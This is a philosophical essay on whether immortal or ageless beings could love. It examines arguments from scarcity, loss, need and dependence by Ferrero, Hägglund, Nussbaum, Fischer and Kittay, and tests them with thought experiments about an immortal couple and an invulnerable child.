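The claim about fullest expression is plausible for sacrifice. A woman who turns down the job she always wanted so that she can look after her brother makes a sacrifice only because the job won't be available later. But people also express love when they are giving nothing up, as when two parents dance at their daughter's wedding. Ferrero gives no reason to think that their love is less fully expressed there than at a sickbed. Scarcity makes a particular kind of loving act possible, and a life without any such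 acts would be missing something even if it contained a great deal of love.

### A child and a friend

Nora and Idris are a married couple in a world where nobody can die. Children there grow up in about 18 years and then stop ageing. Leo, a four-year-old boy, needs a home because his parents have abandoned him. In the same month, Nora's oldest friend, Hanna, has a breakdown after her husband leaves her, and she will need someone with her for several years. Hanna lives so far away that nobody can help both her and Leo.

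If Nora and Idris take Leo in, they can be friends with Hanna for the rest of time. But they will not have been there when she needed them, and she may remember that for thousands of years. If they go to Hanna, someone else will bring Leo up, and they can meet him only later, as a man. They could split up, but then each of them would miss one of the two, and they would lose those years together. (A digital mind might have itself copied and send one copy to each, which raises further questions.)

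Part of Scheffler's point about stages still holds. Leo's childhood is a stage, and it matters that it ends, but it ends because he grows up. Nora and Idris will never grow old together, and middle age will mean nothing to them. In his IEET essay on immortality, Danaher accepts most of Scheffler's argument but is least persuaded by the part about stages, because he can imagine an endless life with stages of limited length. Marriages could have such stages too. Ferrero compares a life that makes sense without finishing to a piece of music that keeps reaching a resolution and moving on. A couple who quarrel, make up and begin again on better terms are doing something similar.

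Many losses and risks also remain. Leo can still be frightened and neglected, and Hanna is already suffering. The fear of death is gone, and with it the terror of parents sitting up with a child who has a high fever. But some losses could be heavier. Oskam and Buben observe that a mortal's regrets end when he dies, while an immortal might live forever with the loss of someone's affection. She would not necessarily regret it more intensely, since she would also have longer to get over it.

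The point about choice holds up best, though not in the form Scheffler gave it. Nora and Idris have to decide whom to help first, they cannot avoid the choice by helping the other person later, and the person they help will know what Nora and Idris gave up. None of this depends on anyone dying. So if the meaning of a gift of time lies partly in what the giver gives up, immortals could give such gifts. They would have fewer occasions to do so than we do, but we cannot tell from Ferrero's theory how many, because his definition of scarcity requires only that some path closes. An endless life with one hard choice every million years would meet that definition, although almost all of it would feel like abundance.

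One objection is that Nora and Idris lose nothing by missing a few years, because infinity minus 14 is still infinity. Richael replies that people can judge their lives at any given moment, without waiting for the total. If two friends meet ten years later than they might have, then on every later date they have known each other for ten years less. In Leo's case, particular years are lost, whatever the total. An endless friendship with a grown man does not include the years from four to 18, just as an infinite list of even numbers does not include seven.

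Immortals who loved mortals would have limited time with them, which is a more familiar kind of scarcity. Richael notes that Elina Makropulos's friends have little time for her, though she has unlimited time for them. Greene similarly suggests that people with infinite lives could devote themselves to people with finite ones, whose short time would make the work urgent.

### Whether missed chances return

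The most serious objection to Ferrero is that an immortal might get every chance again. Ferrero quotes Jorge Luis Borges's story about immortals who know that "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men". If that were true, no option would be lost for good, and Nora and Idris would only be choosing the order in which to pursue their options after all.

Ferrero replies, soundly, that infinite time alone does not determine what will happen in it. Every possible combination of events might eventually occur, the same sequence might repeat for ever, or the world might keep changing, with some things never returning. A reader's comment on Schwitzgebel (2015), *The Immortal's Dilemma*, gives the example of the number 1.010011000111…, in which the runs of zeros and ones get longer and longer. The digits go on for ever without settling into a cycle, and no 9 ever appears.

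Probability does not guarantee that a missed chance will return either. As with a couple's yearly risk of parting, the chance is almost certain to come back if its yearly probability stays fixed, but it may never come back if that probability falls fast enough. A commenter in *On immortality*, a LessWrong discussion, says a return is assured if the world has a finite number of states and can get from any of them to any other. Ferrero's closed paths violate the second requirement.

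Whether paths could stay closed in a real world depends on physics. Schwitzgebel argues, citing a theorem by Henri Poincaré, that a closed system will eventually return as close as you like to any earlier state unless it keeps expanding or taking in new things. Ferrero is answering the claim that a recognisable immortal life is inconceivable, so he needs only one conceivable world in which paths stay closed. An endlessly expanding world is conceivable, but that does not show that people who became immortal in our universe would live in one.

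Ferrero sets overpopulation aside, but if nobody died and the world had room for only so many people, births would have to stop. After the last child grew up, nobody would ever again face the choice between Leo and Hanna. There could still be breakdowns and divorces, but immortals might learn to prevent those too. Ferrero considers a version of this in which immortals have a fixed set of options that are always open, and says that nobody has shown it to be inevitable. He is right, but immortals would not inevitably have an endless supply of unrepeatable occasions for love either.

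An expanding world also brings back the worry that people would change beyond recognition. Schwitzgebel thinks this would happen to anyone who kept having new experiences for ever. Ferrero answers that people never plan for the whole of their future. They try to make sense of a limited stretch of life around the present, and that stretch moves forward with them. Nora could promise to help bring up Leo without knowing who she would be in a million years.

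To show how many human experiences there could be, Schwitzgebel imagines a brain with 100 trillion neurons, each of which can be in any of 100 trillion states. The number of possible combinations has about 1.4 quadrillion digits. If a missed chance came back only after the world had run through anything like that many states, it would be lost for any length of time that people could care about. The objection has no force against an ageless life, which would almost certainly end long before any missed chance came back.

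Even an exact return of the past would not give people a second chance to choose whom to love. Suppose that Nora and Idris choose Hanna, and that after an unimaginably long time the world returns to the state it was in when Leo was four. That state includes everyone's memories, so Nora and Idris do not remember choosing Hanna, and Leo does not remember growing up without them. If they take him in this time, they are not making up for anything. If they do remember, the world has not returned to the same state, and a man who remembers his childhood cannot have it again by returning to a child's body. Duplicates would not provide a second chance either. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, says that an infinite universe plausibly contains infinitely many near-duplicates of everyone you love. A father who missed his daughter's childhood would not get it back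 by raising a girl just like her, and his daughter would have good reason to mind if he thought he had.

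## Whether we can care only for what we can lose

Martin Hägglund holds that people can care only about what they can lose, and concludes that an endless life would leave nobody anything to care about. The premise is plausible, and a version of it may be true, but the conclusion follows only if people who cannot die have nothing else to lose. Two immortal spouses could still lose each other, because either could leave the marriage.

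### The argument from loss

In *Why Mortality Makes Us Free*, an essay that condenses his book *This Life* (2019), Hägglund (2023) writes, "Concern presupposes that something can go wrong or can be lost." Caring about a daughter requires treating how she is doing as something you must respond to, not just feeling warmth when you think of her. If nothing could ever go badly for her, you would have no need to respond. Hägglund calls commitment to something one knows one can lose "secular faith". He thinks everyone who cares about anything has it, including people who believe in heaven.

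His argument rests on three premises:

1. To care about someone is to treat something as being at stake.
2. Nothing is at stake unless it can go wrong or we can lose it.
3. In an eternal life, nothing can go wrong and there is nothing to lose.

If all three are true, nobody living an eternal life could care about anyone.

Williams feared that an endless life would become boring. Hägglund thinks nobody in eternity could even be bored, because boredom requires an activity that one keeps up and could give up. On his view, an eternal activity would continue whether or not anyone kept it up.

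Hägglund thinks we should try to extend and improve our lives together, according to Into the Clarities' *Martin Hägglund, This Life* (2020), a long review of the book. Church Life Journal's *Hägglund's Defense of Faust* reports that he accuses the philosopher Charles Taylor of confusing the wish to live longer with a wish for eternity. His argument is against both a timeless existence, of the kind some Christians expect in heaven, and a life that goes on for ever in time. He holds that "an endless life is just as meaningless as a timeless one." The argument therefore does not apply to an ageless life that can still end.

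### What mourners want

Some of the book's evidence comes from Christians in mourning. After his daughter Magdalena died in 1542, Martin Luther wrote to his friend Justus Jonas that he and his wife ought to rejoice that Magdalena had escaped the power of the flesh, but that nothing relieved their pain, not even the thought of Christ's death (summarised in Biernot and Lombaard, 2020, *Finitude, temporality and the criticism of religion in Martin Hägglund's This Life*). The writer C. S. Lewis, who also believed in eternal life, wrote after his wife died that his heart and body were crying out for her to come back.

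Hägglund infers that what these people love is the person who died. He says that believers who picture heaven as a family reunion at most treat God "as a means for retrieving the mortal beloved". In a review of the book, Brown (2019) calls this an immanent critique, one that starts from what believers care about and tries to show that their care depends on the fragility their doctrine disavows.

People can grieve without secretly doubting that they will be reunited with the dead. Why Evolution Is True's *The New Yorker praises atheism (sort of)* (2019), a post by an atheist, points out that the reunion may be a long time away. Parents cry at the airport when a son emigrates, even if he has booked a flight home for Christmas. Crossway's *Martin Luther, the Loving Father*, an extract from the historian Carl Trueman's book on Luther, describes how Luther believed his daughter was going to a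 better place but, as a creature with a body, still felt the pain of losing her. In John's Gospel, Jesus weeps at the grave of Lazarus although he is about to bring him back to life.

The phrase "the mortal beloved" is also ambiguous. Luther wanted his daughter back, and she was mortal, but it does not follow that he would have loved her less if she could not have died, or that her mortality was part of what he wanted, since if anything he wished she had not died.

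Lewis's grief suggests that love needs time, but Hägglund needs it to show that this time must run out. Lewis took no comfort in thinking of himself and his wife as "unimaginable, supercosmic, eternal somethings", because he missed their days together. Hägglund comments, in a passage from Spectrum's *Life and Grief Observed*, that "love expresses a commitment to caring for another person across time". This is a good reason to doubt that people could love each other in a timeless state, where nobody could do anything for anybody. But a couple with endless lives would have plenty of time to care for each other.

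### Five kinds of eternal life

In *Spiritual Values for Those Without Eternal Life*, Schilbrack (2020) sorts religious teachings about eternal life into five kinds and complains that Hägglund treats all religion as an escape from this world. The last column below applies Hägglund's test to each kind.

| Teaching | Example | Can anything still go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Help in this life, with no claim about eternity | Prayers for an easy birth or good weather | Yes |
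| "Eternity" as a way of speaking about this life | Blake's "eternity in an hour" | Yes |
| Reincarnation | Repeated births into this world | Yes |
| Timeless repose | Aquinas's account of the vision of God | No |
| Everlasting fellowship | Life with God and loved ones in heaven | Depends on how perfect it is |

Reincarnation is a counterexample to the third premise. As Schilbrack says, people who are reborn again and again would be immortal but would still face moral choices, risky hopes and suffering.

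The argument works best against timeless repose. Hägglund's main objection to everlasting fellowship is that people with no deadline would have no reason to act now rather than later. That is an argument about scarce time, much like Scheffler's, and Leo's childhood is a counterexample to it. It does not show that people in such a heaven would have nothing to lose. Schilbrack's grandfather, in his eighties, looked forward to rejoining his wife of 60 years. Neither of them could die again, but unless heaven also prevented conflict between them, they might still quarrel, or one might want more of the other's company than the other wanted to give.

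*Would eternal life be meaningless* (2021), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, makes the general point that Hägglund may be right about a life in which everything is exactly as we want it, but an eternal life need not be like that. The third premise is about perfection rather than eternity, though Christians often expect both.

A defender could make the premise true by definition. Björk (2020), in *A World of Innumerable Inactivities*, quotes the line "If one can no longer die, one is already dead." Anyone who uses "dead" this way will agree that immortals cannot love, since the dead cannot, but will learn nothing about Nora and Idris from it.

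Hägglund's definition of religion causes a similar problem. James Chappel, a reviewer quoted in Mosaic's *A Philosopher's Specious Argument That Religion Must Be Eliminated* (2019), objects that religious people care about the world and other people all the time. According to Chappel, Hägglund responds that they are not acting religiously when they do. Schilbrack replies that even a prayer to a bodhisattva for a child would then count as secular. If every sign of care in a believer counts as secular faith, no believer's behaviour could be evidence against the claim that care requires secular faith.

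Some theologians partly agree with Hägglund. Biernot and Lombaard cite Emmanuel Falque, who holds that believers have to accept their finitude just as atheists do, and that resurrection transforms a life rather than simply prolonging it. They also cite Eberhard Jüngel, who thought that a person's finished life becomes eternal when God takes it up as a whole. Both have an answer to the charge that religion ignores finitude, but neither supports the hope Schilbrack's grandfather had for more time with his wife. Biernot and Lombaard admit that Jüngel's version leaves out the interplay of past, present and future in which people live.

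### Two people who cannot die

Hägglund does discuss lovers like Nora and Idris. In a passage that Love of All Wisdom quotes, he writes that a couple who did not believe their lives were finite would feel no need to make an effort, because they would have "no apprehension that the other person could leave". The post calls this "simply bizarre". An immortal husband can still leave, and an eternity with the wrong person would be worse than a lifetime with them.

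Nora could lose Idris in several ways. He could fall in love with someone else, deceive her for years, or change so much that she no longer recognised him. They could also drift apart. Each possibility gives her a reason to pay attention to him and to the marriage. Hägglund's own explanation of why lovers keep faith, quoted in The Believer's *A Review of*, applies to Nora and Idris. He says lovers sense that "the relation can be lost and thereby requires our fidelity".

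In one respect betrayal does more damage than death. A wife who discovers a long affair may have to revise her view of twenty years she thought were happy, while a husband's death gives his widow no reason to revise her view of their marriage. But death, unlike any separation, deprives the person who dies of everything, so a woman who could have been glad that her former husband was happy elsewhere no longer can. It also rules out any reconciliation in this life.

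Hägglund could use the second difference to argue that with endless time, Nora and Idris could always get back together, so they would lose nothing by separating. But Idris might never want to come back, however much time they had. Even if he did, they would have lost the years they spent apart, just as they would lose Leo's childhood if they missed it.

In his essay, Hägglund says that someone devoted to what they love must run the risk of "losing it or giving it up". In the next sentence he says that "most fundamentally" they must live in relation to their own "irrevocable death". Nothing he has said about loss justifies this step from loss to death. A person can lose someone who has not died. Being able to lose someone also doesn't mean being certain to lose them, although Hägglund writes elsewhere in the book that everything he cares about "will be lost". Nor does losing what one loves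 require being mortal oneself, since Thetis could lose Achilles even though she cannot die.

His only reason for the move is that without death I would believe my time was infinite, and nothing would be at stake in how I spent it. This is the argument from scarce time again. So the argument from loss, even if it is sound, shows only that love requires vulnerability, and Nora is vulnerable although she cannot die. A digital mind with reliable backups would probably be vulnerable too, though what it could lose depends on how the backups work.

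One of Hägglund's points about death does hold. People who could not die could never give their lives for each other. They could give up a century or their freedom, but they could not do one of the things people most admire in lovers and parents.

### A child who is safe

The second premise, that nothing is at stake unless it can go wrong, also needs testing. Suppose Tess knows that her four-year-old daughter Ruby can never die, fall ill or get hurt. Tess does not lock the medicine cabinet, watch Ruby on the stairs or lie awake worrying. But she still cares whether Ruby has friends, whether she tells lies and whether she is happy at school.

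Now suppose that all of this is safe as well, and Ruby is sure to grow up kind, popular and happy. Tess can still make some difference. Say that Ruby's birthday would be a 7 out of 10 without her mother there and a 9 with her. Two points are at stake, although neither birthday is bad and Ruby would not lose anything she already had. Hägglund could call the missing two points a loss. But then his premise is only that what Tess does must matter, which is much weaker than the claim that something precious must be in danger.

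Finally, suppose that Ruby's life will go perfectly whatever Tess does, so Tess has nothing left to do for her. Tess can still delight in Ruby and want to hear about her day, and she would be horrified to learn that Ruby was in danger after all. A wine glass packed so well that it will never break is still fragile, and Tess is likewise still disposed to protect Ruby even though she will never have to. Anyone who says that Tess now admires Ruby without caring about her needs to explain which of the guarantees ended her love, and none of them looks like a good candidate. Parents whose grown children are thriving without their help are a little like Tess, and they don't seem to love their children less.

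We therefore have to distinguish caring for someone from worrying about them. Hägglund does not simply equate the two. He says that the anxiety he has in mind is something a person must have to lead a life at all, and not just a feeling that therapy might remove. Still, he moves easily from one to the other. Peter Gordon's review in The Nation, *Martin Hägglund's Case for Socialism*, quotes his warning that people cannot shut down their sense of risk without losing their capacity for joy and love. This is plausible for someone who avoids attachments for fear of getting hurt, but Tess has nothing to fear and has not shut anything down.

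It also matters whether the risk has to be real or the lover only has to believe in it. Alexander Douglas, who reviewed the book in The Philosopher, quotes the belief version of the premise, on which caring requires that we "believe that what is valued can cease to be". Both versions have results that are hard to accept. On the belief version, Tess could not care about Ruby even if, contrary to what Tess believed, Ruby were in great danger. If the risk must be real, Tess could care in that case, but a father who wrongly believed his invulnerable son was dying could not care about him.

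Hägglund adds that the belief can be implicit in what people do. This accounts for toddlers, who have no theory of loss but scream when their mother leaves the room. It accounts less well for someone like Tess, who takes no precautions. If the only evidence that she believes she could lose Ruby is that she cares about her, the premise is true by definition.

Douglas says that Hägglund insists on the premise without proving it. He offers the counterexample of a child who enjoys the sunshine with no idea that it will pass. Enjoying the sun is very different from caring about a person, but the example does show that joy can come without a sense of how precarious it is, contrary to another of Hägglund's claims.

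A life of eternal torment is a counterexample in which there is nothing good left to lose and the pain can neither stop nor get worse. In the comments under the Love of All Wisdom post, its author wonders what Hägglund would say about such a life. Hägglund says that an eternal activity "is of concern to no one, since it cannot be stopped". But the person in torment would care about the pain more than about anything else, and would also care about a friend in the same condition.

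### The dead and the changeless

Suppose Omar's closest friend, Ben, died ten years ago. Nothing more can happen to Ben, at least if death is the end. Omar still misses him, visits Ben's mother as he promised, and gets angry when people tell lies about Ben. Biernot and Lombaard object that Hägglund's view makes commitment to the dead look close to futile, because Hägglund thinks people care for those who share their finite lives and for what is still to come.

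Hägglund could answer that Omar still has plenty at stake, since he could break his promise or forget what Ben was like. That is true, but Omar loves Ben, whom he can no longer lose. He can still lose his idea of Ben, but Restall (2024), in *Finitude, Eternity, Love, the Good & Martin Hägglund's This Life*, says that a lover who accepted his own idea of the beloved in exchange for the beloved would be making an unfair trade.

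A better answer is that Ben was once at risk and Omar has lost him, so Ben is not an example of someone nobody could ever lose. But his case shows that love can continue after the risk is over. Restall adds that the past is safe from loss. If you climb a mountain, it will always be true that you climbed it, and likewise nothing can now undo Omar's friendship with Ben.

The philosopher D. Z. Phillips, whom Biernot and Lombaard also discuss, thought that the idea of meeting the dead again works in a similar way. He took it to be a picture that believers live by rather than a prediction, and thought it expressed a commitment death cannot destroy. This explains well how a believer might go on caring for a dead parent. But if the idea doesn't predict a reunion, we cannot learn from it whether people reunited for ever could love each other.

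Some people love things that were never at risk. Into the Clarities mentions mathematicians who love numbers themselves, not only their work or their colleagues' company. Their love refutes the claim that people can love only what can perish. But numbers have no interests, so nobody can care about them for their own sake in the way one cares about a friend.

Restall develops the example of a mathematician who devotes her life to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nothing she does can make the conjecture true or false, but she can misunderstand it, waste years on a bad approach or die without a proof. Her devotion is risky even though its object can't change, because her relationship to it can go wrong.

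He thinks that faith in God can be like this. Religious people who regard the sufferings of this world as an illusion are in conflict with secular faith, as Hägglund says. Others see a finite life as part of something infinite but still regard its losses as real. Martin Luther King Jr. was confident that justice would come in the end, but he could still fail in his own lifetime, and justice between people cannot exist unless people bring it about. Restall compares such a believer to a toddler whose loving parent will prevent any real disaster, but who still feels the pain of a scraped knee.

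This defends religious people well against the charge that they cannot take life seriously, though Restall leaves open how much it would matter if no loss could ever be total. It is less of a challenge to the argument from loss, because something can still go wrong in all his examples. The mathematician and King both fit a weaker principle, that caring about something requires some risk in one's relation to it. Only Tess, at the last stage of her story, seems to be a counterexample.

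### The lover's own failures

Hägglund's reply to Robert Pippin, a philosopher and Hegel scholar, is close to this weaker principle. *Limited Time* (Pippin and Hägglund, 2019) records their disagreement about whether caring for a child involves any sense of her fragility. Pippin writes that people care for their children because the children matter to them, regardless of whether everyone will die or whether the children can be kept safe. He says that bringing in faith as well is one thought too many.

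Hägglund answers that a commitment can always fail, because it takes time and somebody has to keep it up, and that understanding this is part of being committed rather than an extra thought. "This is one act, not two," he writes. He concludes that any commitment makes sense only in relation to "the possibility of failure, loss and death".

This deals with the charge that secular faith is something added to love. It does not answer Pippin's other point, that children would matter to their parents even if they were safe, but it improves the argument by moving the risk from the beloved to the lover. Ruby may be safe from illness, but until the last stage of the story Tess could still neglect her and leave her worse off. Hägglund lists death beside failure and loss, but this version of the argument needs only the possibility of failure, since Nora could fail Idris at any time in an endless life.

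Perhaps someone could love without being able to fail at it. Hägglund says that if I could not become bored or dissatisfied with what I do, my engagement would be "a matter of compulsive necessity". But some mothers cannot stop loving a son whatever he does, and we don't usually call this a compulsion. We might if such a mother wanted to stop. Most would not want to, and they can still fail their sons by losing their temper or forgetting to visit.

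A being that could not fail even in these ways would be very unlike us. It would never need to work at staying faithful, and it would be odd to praise its fidelity. But it could want someone's life to go well for that person's own sake, and Hägglund does not show in his reply to Pippin that this would fall short of love.

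## Need, dependence and care

People who love each other usually also need each other, and one old explanation of love starts from this need. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates reports the teaching of a wise woman, Diotima, who says that Eros, the god of love, was born to a mother called Poverty and a father called Resource. He takes after both parents, so he always lacks something and is always clever enough to get it. Diotima thinks human love is like this too, which would mean that a being who lacked nothing could not love.

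Her story concerns what the lover lacks, whereas the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later argued from the needs of the person loved. Nussbaum thought that if nobody needed feeding, protecting or bringing up, people would have little to do for one another and their relationships would become casual. One can accept either argument without the other, since a mother may love a baby who needs her far more than she needs him.

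### The child of Poverty and Resource

Before telling the story, Socrates argues that people desire only what they lack. A healthy man who wants health looks like a counterexample, but Socrates answers that the man wants future health, which he doesn't yet have. Diotima adds that people want good things and want to have them for ever. As Werner explains, she infers that everyone wants to be immortal, because only an immortal could possess anything for ever. Mortals can't live for ever, so they leave something behind, such as children, heroic deeds, works of art or, best of all, virtue and knowledge.

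The answer about health makes the first step much weaker than it looks. If wanting to keep what one has counts as lacking something, everyone whose happiness is not guaranteed lacks something, whether or not they can die. Nora, the immortal wife who had to choose between Leo and Hanna, has Idris today and would like to have him in a thousand years, so she meets Socrates' requirement that a lover lack something.

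The speech also contains a hint that affection may not require any lack. Diotima says that the gods do not desire wisdom, because they are already wise. On her account, they should feel no *eros*, or passionate desire, for anything they have. But she ends by saying that a person who brings forth true virtue becomes dear to the gods. The Greek word for "dear" is related to *philia*, which covers friendship and affection. If the gods can be fond of a good person while lacking nothing, need may explain lovers' longing for each other but not their care.

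In an earlier speech, the comic playwright Aristophanes also traces love to a lack. He says that humans were once double creatures, that the gods cut them in two, and that each half has been looking for the other ever since. He claims that no couple would refuse if the god Hephaestus offered to weld them together. Lovers may feel incomplete when they are apart, but Werner thinks that most would refuse and would be right to. After the welding, neither would exist as a separate person, so neither could want the other's good or give anything up for the other.

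Diotima's claim that people love because they are mortal can also be read to mean that love is worthwhile because it brings us a kind of immortality. Werner replies that love makes nobody immortal, although studies suggest that people in supportive relationships tend to live longer. He adds that anyone who loved for this reason would be using the beloved, and would have reason to choose partners for their power to confer immortality and to leave one for another who had more of it. This second objection is less decisive than the first, because a couple may have a child partly to leave something behind and then love her for her own sake. But their love would then no longer depend on the wish to leave something behind, so the example doesn't support Diotima's claim either.

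### Calypso's offer

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso has kept Odysseus on her island for seven years and offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays. She can't understand why he would rather risk his life at sea to get back to Penelope, who will grow old. In Emily Wilson's translation, which the Magis Center quotes, he agrees that his wife "could never match your beauty" and then says, "But even so, I want to go back home."

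Nussbaum opens "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her book *Love's Knowledge* (1990), with Odysseus's choice between immortality with Calypso and a mortal life at home. She thinks readers want him to leave because the life Calypso offers has no shape. It would be pleasant and kind for ever, but he would have no risks to run, nobody to grieve for and no children to bring up. Nussbaum objects to the wish to exchange human life for the life of a different kind of being, to which our ideas of living well would no longer apply. She does not object to fighting disease.

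Odysseus's refusal of Calypso's offer is poor evidence that he values being mortal. She offers him immortality without his wife, his son or his home, and in his answer he talks about home. To find out what he thinks of mortality, she would have to offer to make him, his wife and his son immortal on Ithaca, and nothing he says suggests that he would refuse.

Calypso is a bad example of a being without needs. The Dickinson College Commentaries describe her in this scene as "in pain, deprived of love and genuinely baffled". She had also cared for someone in need, taking Odysseus in and feeding him after a shipwreck killed his crew. Her love is hardly a model, because she keeps a man who sits on the shore every day and weeps to go home. But she treats him badly because she wants him too much, which a being with no needs would not do. According to the poet Hesiod, she was also a parent, with two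 sons by Odysseus.

### Virtue by virtue

The general argument goes back to Aristotle. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that the gods could not sensibly practise virtues such as justice and courage. They would look ridiculous making contracts and returning deposits, and they have no dangers to face, nobody to give money to and no bad appetites to control. He concludes that the gods must spend their time in contemplation, and that contemplation is therefore the best activity for us too. Nussbaum concludes instead that the gods lack much of what makes a human life good.

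In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), Martha Nussbaum puts this in terms of risk. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as saying, "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage." She emphasizes death more in "Mortal Immortals", an essay first published in 1989 and revised for *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), her book on Greek and Roman philosophy after Aristotle. The essay discusses the Roman poet Lucretius, who followed Epicurus in teaching that death is nothing to fear. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, quotes its central claim, that if we took away "all finitude in general, mortality in particular", nothing would still have value in the way that things have value for us now. He replies that other dangers could account for most of what she attributes to death.

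Nussbaum says that courage involves a way of acting in the face of death. Fischer answers that people could also show courage in the face of terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Nussbaum had already allowed for this when she mentioned "serious damage", which an immortal could suffer.

She describes moderation as the management of appetite in a being whom excess can make ill and eventually kill. Fischer does not discuss this virtue separately, but his approach extends to it. A man whose liver could not be damaged could still get so drunk that he ruined his daughter's wedding. He would have less reason to drink moderately for the sake of his own body, but just as much reason to do so for her sake.

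Nussbaum holds that justice and generosity concern the distribution of things, like food, that people need to live. Fischer replies that people who were sure to stay alive might still need a fair share of resources to have a decent life. His case is, if anything, stronger than this, because someone who could not starve to death could go hungry for a thousand years, and a neighbour who shared a meal with him would relieve a worse misfortune than any famine we know.

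Children's need for their parents is the case that matters most for love. Nussbaum writes that if children did not need parents in order "to survive and grow", human relationships would increasingly take on the "optional, playful character" of relationships among Homer's gods. But immortality would guarantee only survival, and Fischer points out that children would still need protection from physical and psychological harm. Hephaestus is an example in the *Iliad*. His mother, Hera, threw him out of heaven because he was lame. He could not die, but he says he would have suffered greatly if the sea goddesses Thetis and Eurynome had not caught him and taken him in. He lived with them for nine years and still speaks of Thetis with gratitude.

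Fischer similarly argues that immortal spouses would have reason to work at staying together, because they could still lose each other, as Nora and Idris could. He thinks they would have to weigh any hope of making up or finding someone else against the prospect of many failures.

Nussbaum's last argument, from scarce time, is that people pursue things intensely because they know they cannot do so indefinitely many times. Fischer replies, partly as a joke, that an immortal would still find it hard to publish a paper in a leading philosophy journal, and that colleagues might scorn someone who had managed it only once in such a long life.

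### Whether the gods' love is only play

Homer's gods often behave as Nussbaum says. In the first book of the *Iliad*, Zeus and Hera quarrel over the war, but by the end of dinner everyone is laughing, because nothing much will happen to either of them. But when the warrior Diomedes wounds Aphrodite as she tries to carry her son out of the battle, she runs to her own mother, Dione, who holds her, strokes her and heals the wound. In the *Homeric Hymn to Demeter*, the god of the underworld takes Demeter's daughter, Persephone. Neither goddess can die, yet Demeter searches for nine days without eating, then lets the crops fail until Zeus arranges for Persephone to come back. Greek poets could evidently imagine immortals who loved each other in earnest, and they gave those immortals pain or separation to deal with.

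Calling a friendship "optional" could mean that nobody would die if it ended, that nobody would suffer badly, or that nobody would lose anything worth having. Immortality guarantees only that nobody would die, which is already true of most adult friendships. A wife with her own salary can leave her husband more easily than her great-grandmother could have left hers, but it doesn't follow that she loves him less. If he can support himself too, she may have better evidence that he stays because he wants to.

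*Nussbaum: Immortal Mortals* (2009), a blog post about Nussbaum's essay, reads her as also implying that a friendship lacks some depth if one friend is unable to sacrifice herself for the other. The post gives the example of a woman who would give up anything for her friend, including her life, but never needs to. Her love does not seem any less valuable for that. The example does not fully match the case of an immortal, because this woman could die for her friend and an immortal could not. But if the value of her love lies in how much her friend matters to her, it is hard to see why losing the ability to die would reduce it.

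Fischer's reply succeeds against the claim about mortality but is weaker against the claim about "all finitude in general", because each of his examples replaces death with another misfortune. Nussbaum could still be right about immortals who could also never be hurt, lonely or poor. They would have no use for courage, and much of what parents and spouses do for each other would be pointless.

### What Nussbaum withdrew

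Nussbaum later gave up the argument from mortality she had made in *The Therapy of Desire*. According to Ferrero, she recanted twice, in her 1999 reply to Fischer and in "The Damage of Death" (2013). Soifer (2017), reviewing *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, the collection that includes the 2013 paper, reports that she criticises "a younger Martha" in part of the paper. Nussbaum also rejects Williams's claim that immortality would have to be tedious.

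Soifer reports another change in Nussbaum's thinking, which is easy to confuse with this one. Nussbaum had always thought Epicurus was wrong to say that death is nothing to us, but she now thinks so for different reasons, which she partly credits to Fischer. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death* quotes her new view that most deaths are bad for people "because they interrupt their cherished projects". This view alone would not have required her to give up the older argument, because a death can be bad for the person who dies even if people in general are better off being mortal. Similarly, a tax can be bad for each taxpayer and still pay for something they all need.

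Soifer still has some doubts about whether immortality would be desirable, and she lists three situations that concern her. One person might live forever while everyone around her aged, or a rich minority might live forever at the expense of the poor. If everyone lived forever, the world might be unable to support them, and relations between the generations, including having and raising children, might suffer. These are serious worries about who would be immortal and how many people there would be, but they are not reasons to think that immortals could not love.

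The worry about children is the most relevant to love, and how serious it is depends on whether people would be deathless or only ageless. If ageless people had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year and the population stayed the same size, there would be one birth a year for every 1,000 people. Children under 18 would make up less than 2% of the population, compared with about 30% today. People would still have about two children each on average, because two parents need two children to replace them. Raising them one after the other would take 36 years of an average life of 1,000 years. A typical person would therefore do as much parenting as now, but it would take up a much smaller part of their life. In a deathless population with no room to grow, there would eventually be no children at all.

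If no one died and no more children were born, it is not obvious who would lose. Lucretius tells his readers to accept death because later generations need the matter in the readers' bodies, and Nussbaum thought this a strong argument. O'Keefe (2003), in *Lucretius on the Cycle of Life and the Fear of Death*, objects that Lucretius cannot consistently appeal to the interests of the unborn, since he says elsewhere that a person who never exists cannot be worse off for it. If O'Keefe is right, the loss would fall on the living, who would have friends, lovers and grown-up children but no small children to love. That would be a real loss of a relational good, even in a world with plenty of other kinds of love.

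### Dependency work

Everyone depends on others for part of their life, and some people do for all of it. Eva Feder Kittay argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that many philosophers overlook this when they write about society as if it consisted of healthy adults who can look after themselves. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and will always need help with eating, washing and moving about. Kittay calls looking after people in this position "dependency work". It makes the carer dependent too, because someone who spends her days attending to another person's needs cannot fully provide for herself, so Kittay thinks society owes carers support. Her model is the *doula*, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

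Kittay's argument is about justice, but it also explains how dependence can produce love. She does not claim that love would be impossible without dependence. A carer has to learn what a particular person wants, often without being told, and put it ahead of her own wishes for hours at a time. Years of this can create an attachment that neither of them would have chosen in advance. Sesha cannot repay her mother in kind, but Kittay describes her as affectionate and full of joy, especially in music, and counts this as something she gives to those around her.

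A world without dependence would have no care work, so we have to ask whether that work is valuable only because people need it. This seems true of caring for the sick. No loving father would refuse a cure for his son's leukaemia in order to go on nursing him. He might be grateful for how close they had become in the hospital and still wish the boy had never been ill.

Infancy is different, because few parents would want their daughter to be born with the abilities of a 20-year-old, even though it would spare everyone a great deal of trouble. They want to teach her to talk, watch her find out what she likes, and partly shape who she becomes. For this to happen, she has to start out unable to do things. But she does not have to be in danger, since a child who could not starve or fall ill could still learn to talk from her parents. So Fischer's immortal children would still have most of the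 dependence that people would be sorry to lose.

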